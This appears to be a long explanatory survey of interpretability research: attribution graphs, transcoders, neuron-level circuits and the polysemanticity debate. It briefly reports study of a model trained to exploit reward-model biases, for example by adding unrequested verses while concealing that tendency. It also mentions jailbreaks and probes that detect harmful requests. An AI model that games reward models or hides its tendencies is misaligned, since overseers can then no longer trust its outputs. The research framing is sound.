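The weight includes every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads, but not routes through other features, which appear in the graph as paths of several edges.

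Pruning requires a measure of influence along all such paths. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Suppose the answer gets 60% of its input from Texas features, 20% directly from the word "Dallas" and 20% from an error node. The Texas features get 90% of their input from "Dallas" and 10% from another error node. The influence of "Dallas" on the answer is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges for a whole graph, the influence between every pair of nodes is

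B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The same calculation measures how much a graph explains. In the example, 74% of the influence reaches the answer without passing through an error node, so the *replacement score* is 0.74. A second measure, the *completeness score*, gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs mostly come from features. For one prompt from a patent text, a CLT scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while separate transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

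With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges. For one acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Other pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is why step 7 is necessary.

In the grouping step, researchers combine features that play the same part in a given prompt into a *supernode*. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so researchers group the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Researchers can also mislabel features. Even in addition, where Ameisen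 and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, they at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

### A worked example: Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could produce this answer by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

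The attribution graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of some capital. Together, the two groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the answer. Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin". The labels simplify a good deal. For example, one "Texas" feature is active mainly in text about Texan law and government, but only the state matters for this prompt.

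Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups before testing them in the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

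Lindsey and colleagues tested the intermediate step more directly by swapping features. They built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found its "California" features. They then inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain unless the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, though some needed stronger activation.

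These tests are coarser than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They kept the attention patterns fixed. Within the chosen range, the effects on other features agree with the graph by construction, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Exact predictions can also fail. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

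### Hours per prompt

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's summary of the two papers reported that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, a satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours.

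That explanation covers one output token. Explaining every token in a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 graphs, or 3,000 hours at the same rate. Researchers can explain only a few tokens instead, but they then have to know which ones matter.

The CLT must also be trained once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one H100, a graphics processor used for AI, for a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. A CLT has more parameters than separate transcoders with the same number of features, but it needs fewer features, so it performs about as well or better with the same training compute.

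In 2025, Anthropic supported the release of open-source tools for building the graphs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list versions by several groups, including a library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Training a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with another library, *CLT-Forge* (2026), took 17 hours on eight H100s. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also take images, using a separate transcoder for each layer. These tools can now produce graphs for many open models, but people still have to interpret them.

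### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

An SAE or transcoder learns a set of features called its *dictionary*. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for the 18-layer model rebuilt the MLP outputs with an error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features. The larger model's error was nearly twice as high, even though its dictionary had three times as many features.

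Error nodes can dominate the graph when a prompt is unusual. In one prompt, misspellings and random capitals disguised a request for password-stealing software. Claude refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for safety work, which often deals with deliberately unusual prompts.

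Even a good reconstruction may use a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected copy. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over later layers. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions, but they matched the direction of the effects slightly less well and the size much less well. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first feature had on the second. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing what to test, but not reliable enough to replace testing.

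In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. An SAE can apparently reconstruct most of the data without finding the features that produced it. Real language models may differ from this artificial setting, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

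The usual scores have improved gradually. CLT-Forge reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets all layers draw on one budget of active features instead of giving each layer a fixed number, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the calculated connections belong to the substitute, and that there is no bound on how much the substitute's errors affect them.

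### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a broad feature into several narrow ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each relevant feature responded to only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. So a researcher who finds a "say during" feature on one prompt can't assume it will appear on the next. Grouping related features into supernodes gets around the problem for one graph, but the researcher has to group them again for every new prompt.

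In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The penalty in the training loss encourages this. Suppose the model represents New York by adding a "US city" direction and a "New York" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE could reconstruct the sum with two features of value 1, at a penalty of 2λ. It could also learn a single feature along the diagonal, with value √2, which gives the same reconstruction at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "US city" feature then stays off for New York, and a researcher following that feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent New York as a US city.

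Ameisen and colleagues illustrate absorption with an example of this kind but don't measure how often it occurs. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw neither splitting nor absorption in their transcoders by default, so their severity may depend on the training method. The newer Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow features together and seem to have reduced absorption considerably.

### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

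Training starts from random weights. If the features belong to the model, two runs that differ only in these weights should find mostly the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted a match when two features read and wrote in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7):

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match in the other run | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations |
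|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger added only about 12,000 stable features. At every size, features without a match accounted for most of the activity, so two researchers who trained their own transcoders could get quite different nodes for the same prompt.

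The training method explains part of this. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, many features stayed close to their random starting directions, and these mostly had no counterpart among the model's neurons. In a run with JumpReLU, most of the active features moved much further. An unstable feature may still be meaningful, since there may be several reasonable ways to divide up the same activity. But its label then describes one possible division, and the researcher can't tell from the reconstruction error whether the model uses that division.

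### Attention and inactive features

CLTs replace only the MLP layers. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information a head moves but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the mechanism, in which an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". Researchers had explained this mechanism years earlier with older methods.

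Multiple-choice questions cause the same difficulty. For a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the label B in the prompt, but did not show why the model picked that label. With further work by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct answer. Like Lieberum and colleagues in Chinchilla, they could trace how the model produced the chosen label much better than how it chose it.

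Explaining attention requires pairs of features, because a head compares a query with a key and each is a sum over the features present at its position. The attention score is therefore a sum over all pairs of query and key features. In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the important pair would be "this word is Aunt" in the query and "the word before was Aunt" in the key. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions.

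*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added such pairs to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) avoids checking every pair by looking for a few directions in a head's queries and keys that carry a known property. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, it found directions for categories of meaning and for links between items in a prompt. Researchers have to choose the property in advance, so the method is better suited to checking an idea than to finding one.

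Some methods also replace the attention layers. An early design in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the *multitoken transcoder*, gave each feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which learns to produce an attention layer's output with a much larger set of simple heads. These heads learn their own attention patterns, and only a few are active on each token. Each head writes along a single direction, so its output is easier to describe than an ordinary head's.

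The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B in a release that Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that graphs for this *complete replacement model* contain attention features as well as MLP features. For each attention feature, a researcher can look up which individual features and feature pairs made it attend from one position to another, which the older graphs did not show. But each additional replacement can introduce new errors, and the graphs now have more kinds of node to label.

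*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect, then builds attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). To account for 90% of the attribution, these graphs needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than graphs of the original model. However, they explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

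The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default on questions, but features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". The comparison worked because they had a good idea of which prompts to compare.

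### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, but the weights between transcoder features are the same for all prompts, so researchers could in principle read a general circuit directly from the weights. However, many of the large weights are interference from superposition and connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

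They filtered the weights by how often two features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × average(value of s × value of t) / average(value of t)

After this adjustment, more of the top connections made sense. But if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero. The adjustment therefore removes the kind of suppression that keeps the "can't answer" features off. Limiting the analysis to a narrow subject worked better. Among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, most connections were interpretable.

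### Useful for detection, or for discovery?

Researchers can also judge features by whether they help with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAEs could detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They compared the SAEs with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to find one useful direction in the activations. They expected SAE features to do well on unfamiliar data, since a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They therefore ran the final test on new datasets and new *jailbreaks*, or wordings meant to get around a model's refusals.

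The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. A classifier using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features could, and it also passed a test on similar data, but it did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. They still gave SAE research a lower priority later.

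*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on 113 classification tasks. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team built a stronger conventional baseline.

Defenders reply that detection is the wrong test. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE or transcoder can reveal features nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues largely accept this and still recommend SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour. Using an SAE, they found that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before the main comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. But they think they could have found the problem without an SAE, and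 Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws about as well with simpler methods.

Lindsey and colleagues offer a stronger case for discovery. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. One CLT feature responded to texts describing these biases. It was also active on all 100 short prompts in a chat format, but on only one of them without the format. The model exploited one of the biases by adding an unrequested verse about its own poem. Inhibiting the feature and several related ones cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The features connected this odd habit to a general tendency that the model was trained not to mention. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew about that tendency, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have recognised it from the features alone.

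## Reading the neurons directly

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are worth the extra training and errors only if a model's own neurons are too hard to read. Most of the field assumed the neurons were too hard to read because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that this assumption is largely wrong and that researchers can trace a computation through the neurons themselves.

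Some of the evidence came from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. Such a feature reads and writes in nearly the same directions as one neuron, and its values follow that neuron's activations. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as the features. But the transcoders also had features for many interpretable concepts that have no neuron of their own, and researchers who gave up transcoders would lose those features.

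Research on single neurons had also continued. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists studies that found neurons for particular words and phrases, neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is, and families of neurons that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2. These studies covered selected cases and did not establish whether neurons could replace learned features in tracing a whole circuit.

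### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers to represent the neurons. An MLP layer first computes an activation for each neuron. It then multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed *output vector* and adds the results to produce the layer's output. The earlier comparisons used the entries of this sum to represent the neurons.

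Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and an output vector of (1, −1, 0.5), so it adds (2, −2, 1) to the residual stream. This contribution takes one node in a circuit made of neurons but three in a circuit made of output entries, where each entry also contains contributions from every other neuron in the layer.

In Llama and most other recent models, a neuron's activation is itself a product:

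activation = SiLU(g) × u

Both g and u are weighted sums of what the layer reads from the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that stays close to zero unless g is positive. Because u can have either sign, the neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's *poles* and often describe them separately.

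Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should score "like" above "likes". They ranked nodes on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, built circuits from the highest-ranked nodes, and tested them on 40 other pairs with rescaled versions of two measures that Wang and colleagues had used:

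faithfulness = (circuit alone − all nodes ablated) / (whole model − all nodes ablated)

completeness = (circuit ablated − all nodes ablated) / (whole model − all nodes ablated)

Each term is an average logit difference under mean ablation. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.8, the model without the circuit 0.2 and the model without any of the nodes 0, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. (The completeness score for attribution graphs is a different measure.)

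Using activations in place of outputs made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, though they were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The remaining gap came from the ranking method. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages gradients taken at several points between the two prompts. Arora and colleagues switched to *RelP*, short for relevance patching, which needs only one gradient calculation:

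score = change in the activation between the prompts × gradient of the logit difference

RelP takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that freezes the attention patterns and rescaling factors, as attribution graphs do. It also treats SiLU as multiplication by a fixed number. For g = 2, SiLU gives 1.76, which is 2 × 0.88, so RelP uses a slope of 0.88. The true slope at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 would credit the input with 2.18, more than SiLU produced. When two factors are multiplied together, RelP halves the credit each one receives. If factors of 3 and 2 multiply to 6, ordinary gradients credit each factor with 6, or 12 in total, and halving both makes the credit add up to 6.

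With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is roughly the number of nodes needed with SAE features. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position. They tested the chosen neurons on the original model, so the simplifications affected only the choice of neurons. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked nodes without a second, contrasting sentence. This matters in practice because most behaviours in ordinary text have no natural contrasting sentence.

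The connections were less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest edges between them. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach just over 80% faithfulness. Unlike 200 neurons, that is too many for a researcher to read through.

### Dallas and Austin again

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. Each already had an automatically written description. The team picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found with a cross-layer transcoder in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

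Strengthening or reversing a group changed the model's top answer as expected from its label for five of the six groups, all except "state". For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. One neuron in the "say a capital" group also had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind. In most cases, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital by setting that neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value.

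So single neurons can have clear and consistent roles in a reasoning step, and the researchers found them without a second network. But they chose these 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the example gives little evidence about whether the other 234 neurons that the method selected are readable.

### The case that polysemanticity was a misreading

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable. He calls the piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the field's prospects. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly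 interested in this work.

Cammarata first reinterprets the evidence from InceptionV1, an early image model, that had persuaded many researchers, including himself. One of the model's neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. The second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. He and his colleagues had concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

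He then retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed, keeping its size and training data the same. In the original model, his team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. In the retrained one, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, where larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller networks should have combined unrelated things in the same neuron instead. This is evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's uninterpretable neurons.

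Results from older architectures are less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image model, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is compatible with Cammarata's account, since he also finds the later layers of the original InceptionV1 messy. But it does mean that neurons aren't readable by default and that the architecture affects how readable they are.

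Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts detecting related patterns, then patterns related to those. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, two patterns share a neuron only because they rarely interfere, so no chain of related patterns would connect them.

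Copies of a model saved during training can show whether such a chain exists, and Cammarata says he has found this kind of growth everywhere he has looked. But a long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so without a rule for how closely related each step must be, someone could explain almost any odd neuron this way after the fact.

Neurons could be readable even if other parts of the model use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is using its full capacity, but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would produce so much interference that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. She also cites results from Goodfire, whose method for dividing a model's weights into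 parts found fewer active parts than neurons in the MLPs. If she is right, the toy models of superposition could describe the stream reasonably well but MLP layers poorly.

### What counts as one job

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

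Better tools account for some of the difference. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to unrelated text. On closer inspection, the next word in that text was often "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

The 90% figure also depends on whether weak activations count. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so a researcher who includes these responses will count several related meanings instead of one. Liu and colleagues, who grouped automatically written activation conditions, found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the gap could come from the counting rules, though the models also differ. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold and says he included a number partly because early readers felt lost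 without one. He thinks it matters more why several things share a neuron.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes the problem more general. It lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning:

- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays one causal role in the computation.
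- Nobody can split it into smaller parts.

A neuron can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the neuron. An audit that reports only that a neuron has "one main job" is therefore hard to compare with other results.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, ran more exact tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs called experts and uses a *router* to choose a few of them for each token.

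| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations | the prediction error (loss) rises by 2.9% |
| Use a neuron's description to predict whether it fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Use the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token | recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Use the description to write text that activates the neuron | activations stronger than any in a 10-billion-token collection |

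The ablation result means that on ordinary text, the model's prediction at any one token depends mostly on a small number of strong activations. Different neurons are strong on different tokens, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. An average can also hide failures in rare behaviours, some of which could matter for safety. Suppose the normal loss is 2, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If the ablation ruined the prediction of one token in every 1,000, adding 10 to the loss there, the average would rise by only 0.01.

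In a published reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. As models get larger, they need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rises in all four families of *dense* models, which use every neuron for every token:

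| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons matters more than the share to someone who has to read them. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left the *shared expert*, which processes every token, untouched. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% under a more efficient rule that ranks all neurons together. That is still sparse, but less so than 7.8%.

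The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

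Tigges and colleagues look at the texts that activate a neuron, and also trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They group similar patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron whose main mode was for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote its description.

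Predicting activations is a better test than looking for a pattern among the strongest examples, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found such patterns even for random directions. But random text makes the test easy, since most passages have nothing to do with Colorado and a judge can reject them without knowing exactly what the neuron detects. Passages about Utah, or ones that mention Colorado without activating the neuron, would make it much harder.

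A highly accurate judge can also produce many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would actually activate it.

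The simulation test is harder for a description to pass, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablate the neuron, substitute the predicted activations and measure how much of the damage this repairs. They report the result as a share of the damage that could be repaired. If ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be repaired, a score of 73% means that the simulation recovers about 0.006. The score applies to strong activations, and they found that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken. It also applies to ablating a single neuron. If researchers simulated thousands of neurons at once, the errors could build up from layer to layer.

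Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that such results depend on the choice of texts. Interpretability is meant to help people anticipate behaviour in new situations, so descriptions should also work on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and jailbreaks. Learned features have failed on one disguised harmful request, for which Ameisen and colleagues' graph consisted mostly of error nodes. Neuron circuits have no error nodes, but a description based on ordinary text could still be wrong on such a prompt.

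### What a neuron writes

An unclear set of triggers matters less if a neuron always makes the same contribution. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. By the criteria above, the neuron arguably has a single causal role even though its inputs aren't coherent.

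To interpret output vectors, they used the *J-lens*, which translates a direction at an intermediate layer into the words that direction makes more likely. The lens uses Jacobians averaged over many token positions. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number later in the model changes when a number at the intermediate layer changes slightly. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

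This result is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one function. A neuron with many unrelated triggers still counts as clean if its output has one meaning, and a researcher who wants to predict when it fires still has to learn the triggers. The count of clean neurons also depends on the lens, because a neuron that mixes two concepts will look clean if the original lens misses one of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions add a great deal of noise to the lens's average, and that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning.

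Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers the practical worry that each layer might use its own code, which researchers would have to decipher separately.

Their third finding is that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. They confirm earlier work showing that facts are spread over many neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But a researcher can still read the fact from these neurons, even though no single one stores it. That would make the long search for the one layer that holds a fact less important, at least for explanation. The finding is less encouraging for editing, because removing a fact requires changing many neurons, which may also serve other facts.

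The second part, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests neurons in practical safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trained classifiers had also beaten SAE features at detecting harmful requests, but neurons require no training. Adding a neuron's output vector to the stream steered a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

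### From readable neurons to an understood computation

Critics can accept these measurements and still doubt that they make a large model much easier to understand. The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood.

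Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how the model combines neurons. In the Dallas example, the labels "Texas" and "say a capital" suggest how the model reaches "Austin", but the 257 neurons in that circuit form 32,896 pairs, and any pair may interact. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built a program that groups and describes the neurons.

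The unexplained 2 to 4% is also large in absolute terms. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, it amounts to 40,000 to 80,000 poles. These may matter at least as much as the others, and the strange or rare behaviours that worry safety researchers could depend on them disproportionately.

Neurons are also only in the MLP layers, so neuron circuits don't explain attention, and neither do most attribution graphs. In the Mary and John task, even a perfect description of every neuron would not explain why the name mover heads attend to "Mary".

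## Training a network whose circuits are small

Every method so far takes the trained network as given. Even when a few hundred neurons account for a behaviour, as in Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, there can be 100,000 connections between them. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead train transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

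Leo Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that other methods can also encourage sparse connections, but setting weights to zero is a simple way to be sure that none of the remaining weights are interference from superposition. Gao sees having to train a new model as a drawback, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

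### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are small transformers in the style of GPT-2, trained on Python code. Each training step works as follows:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
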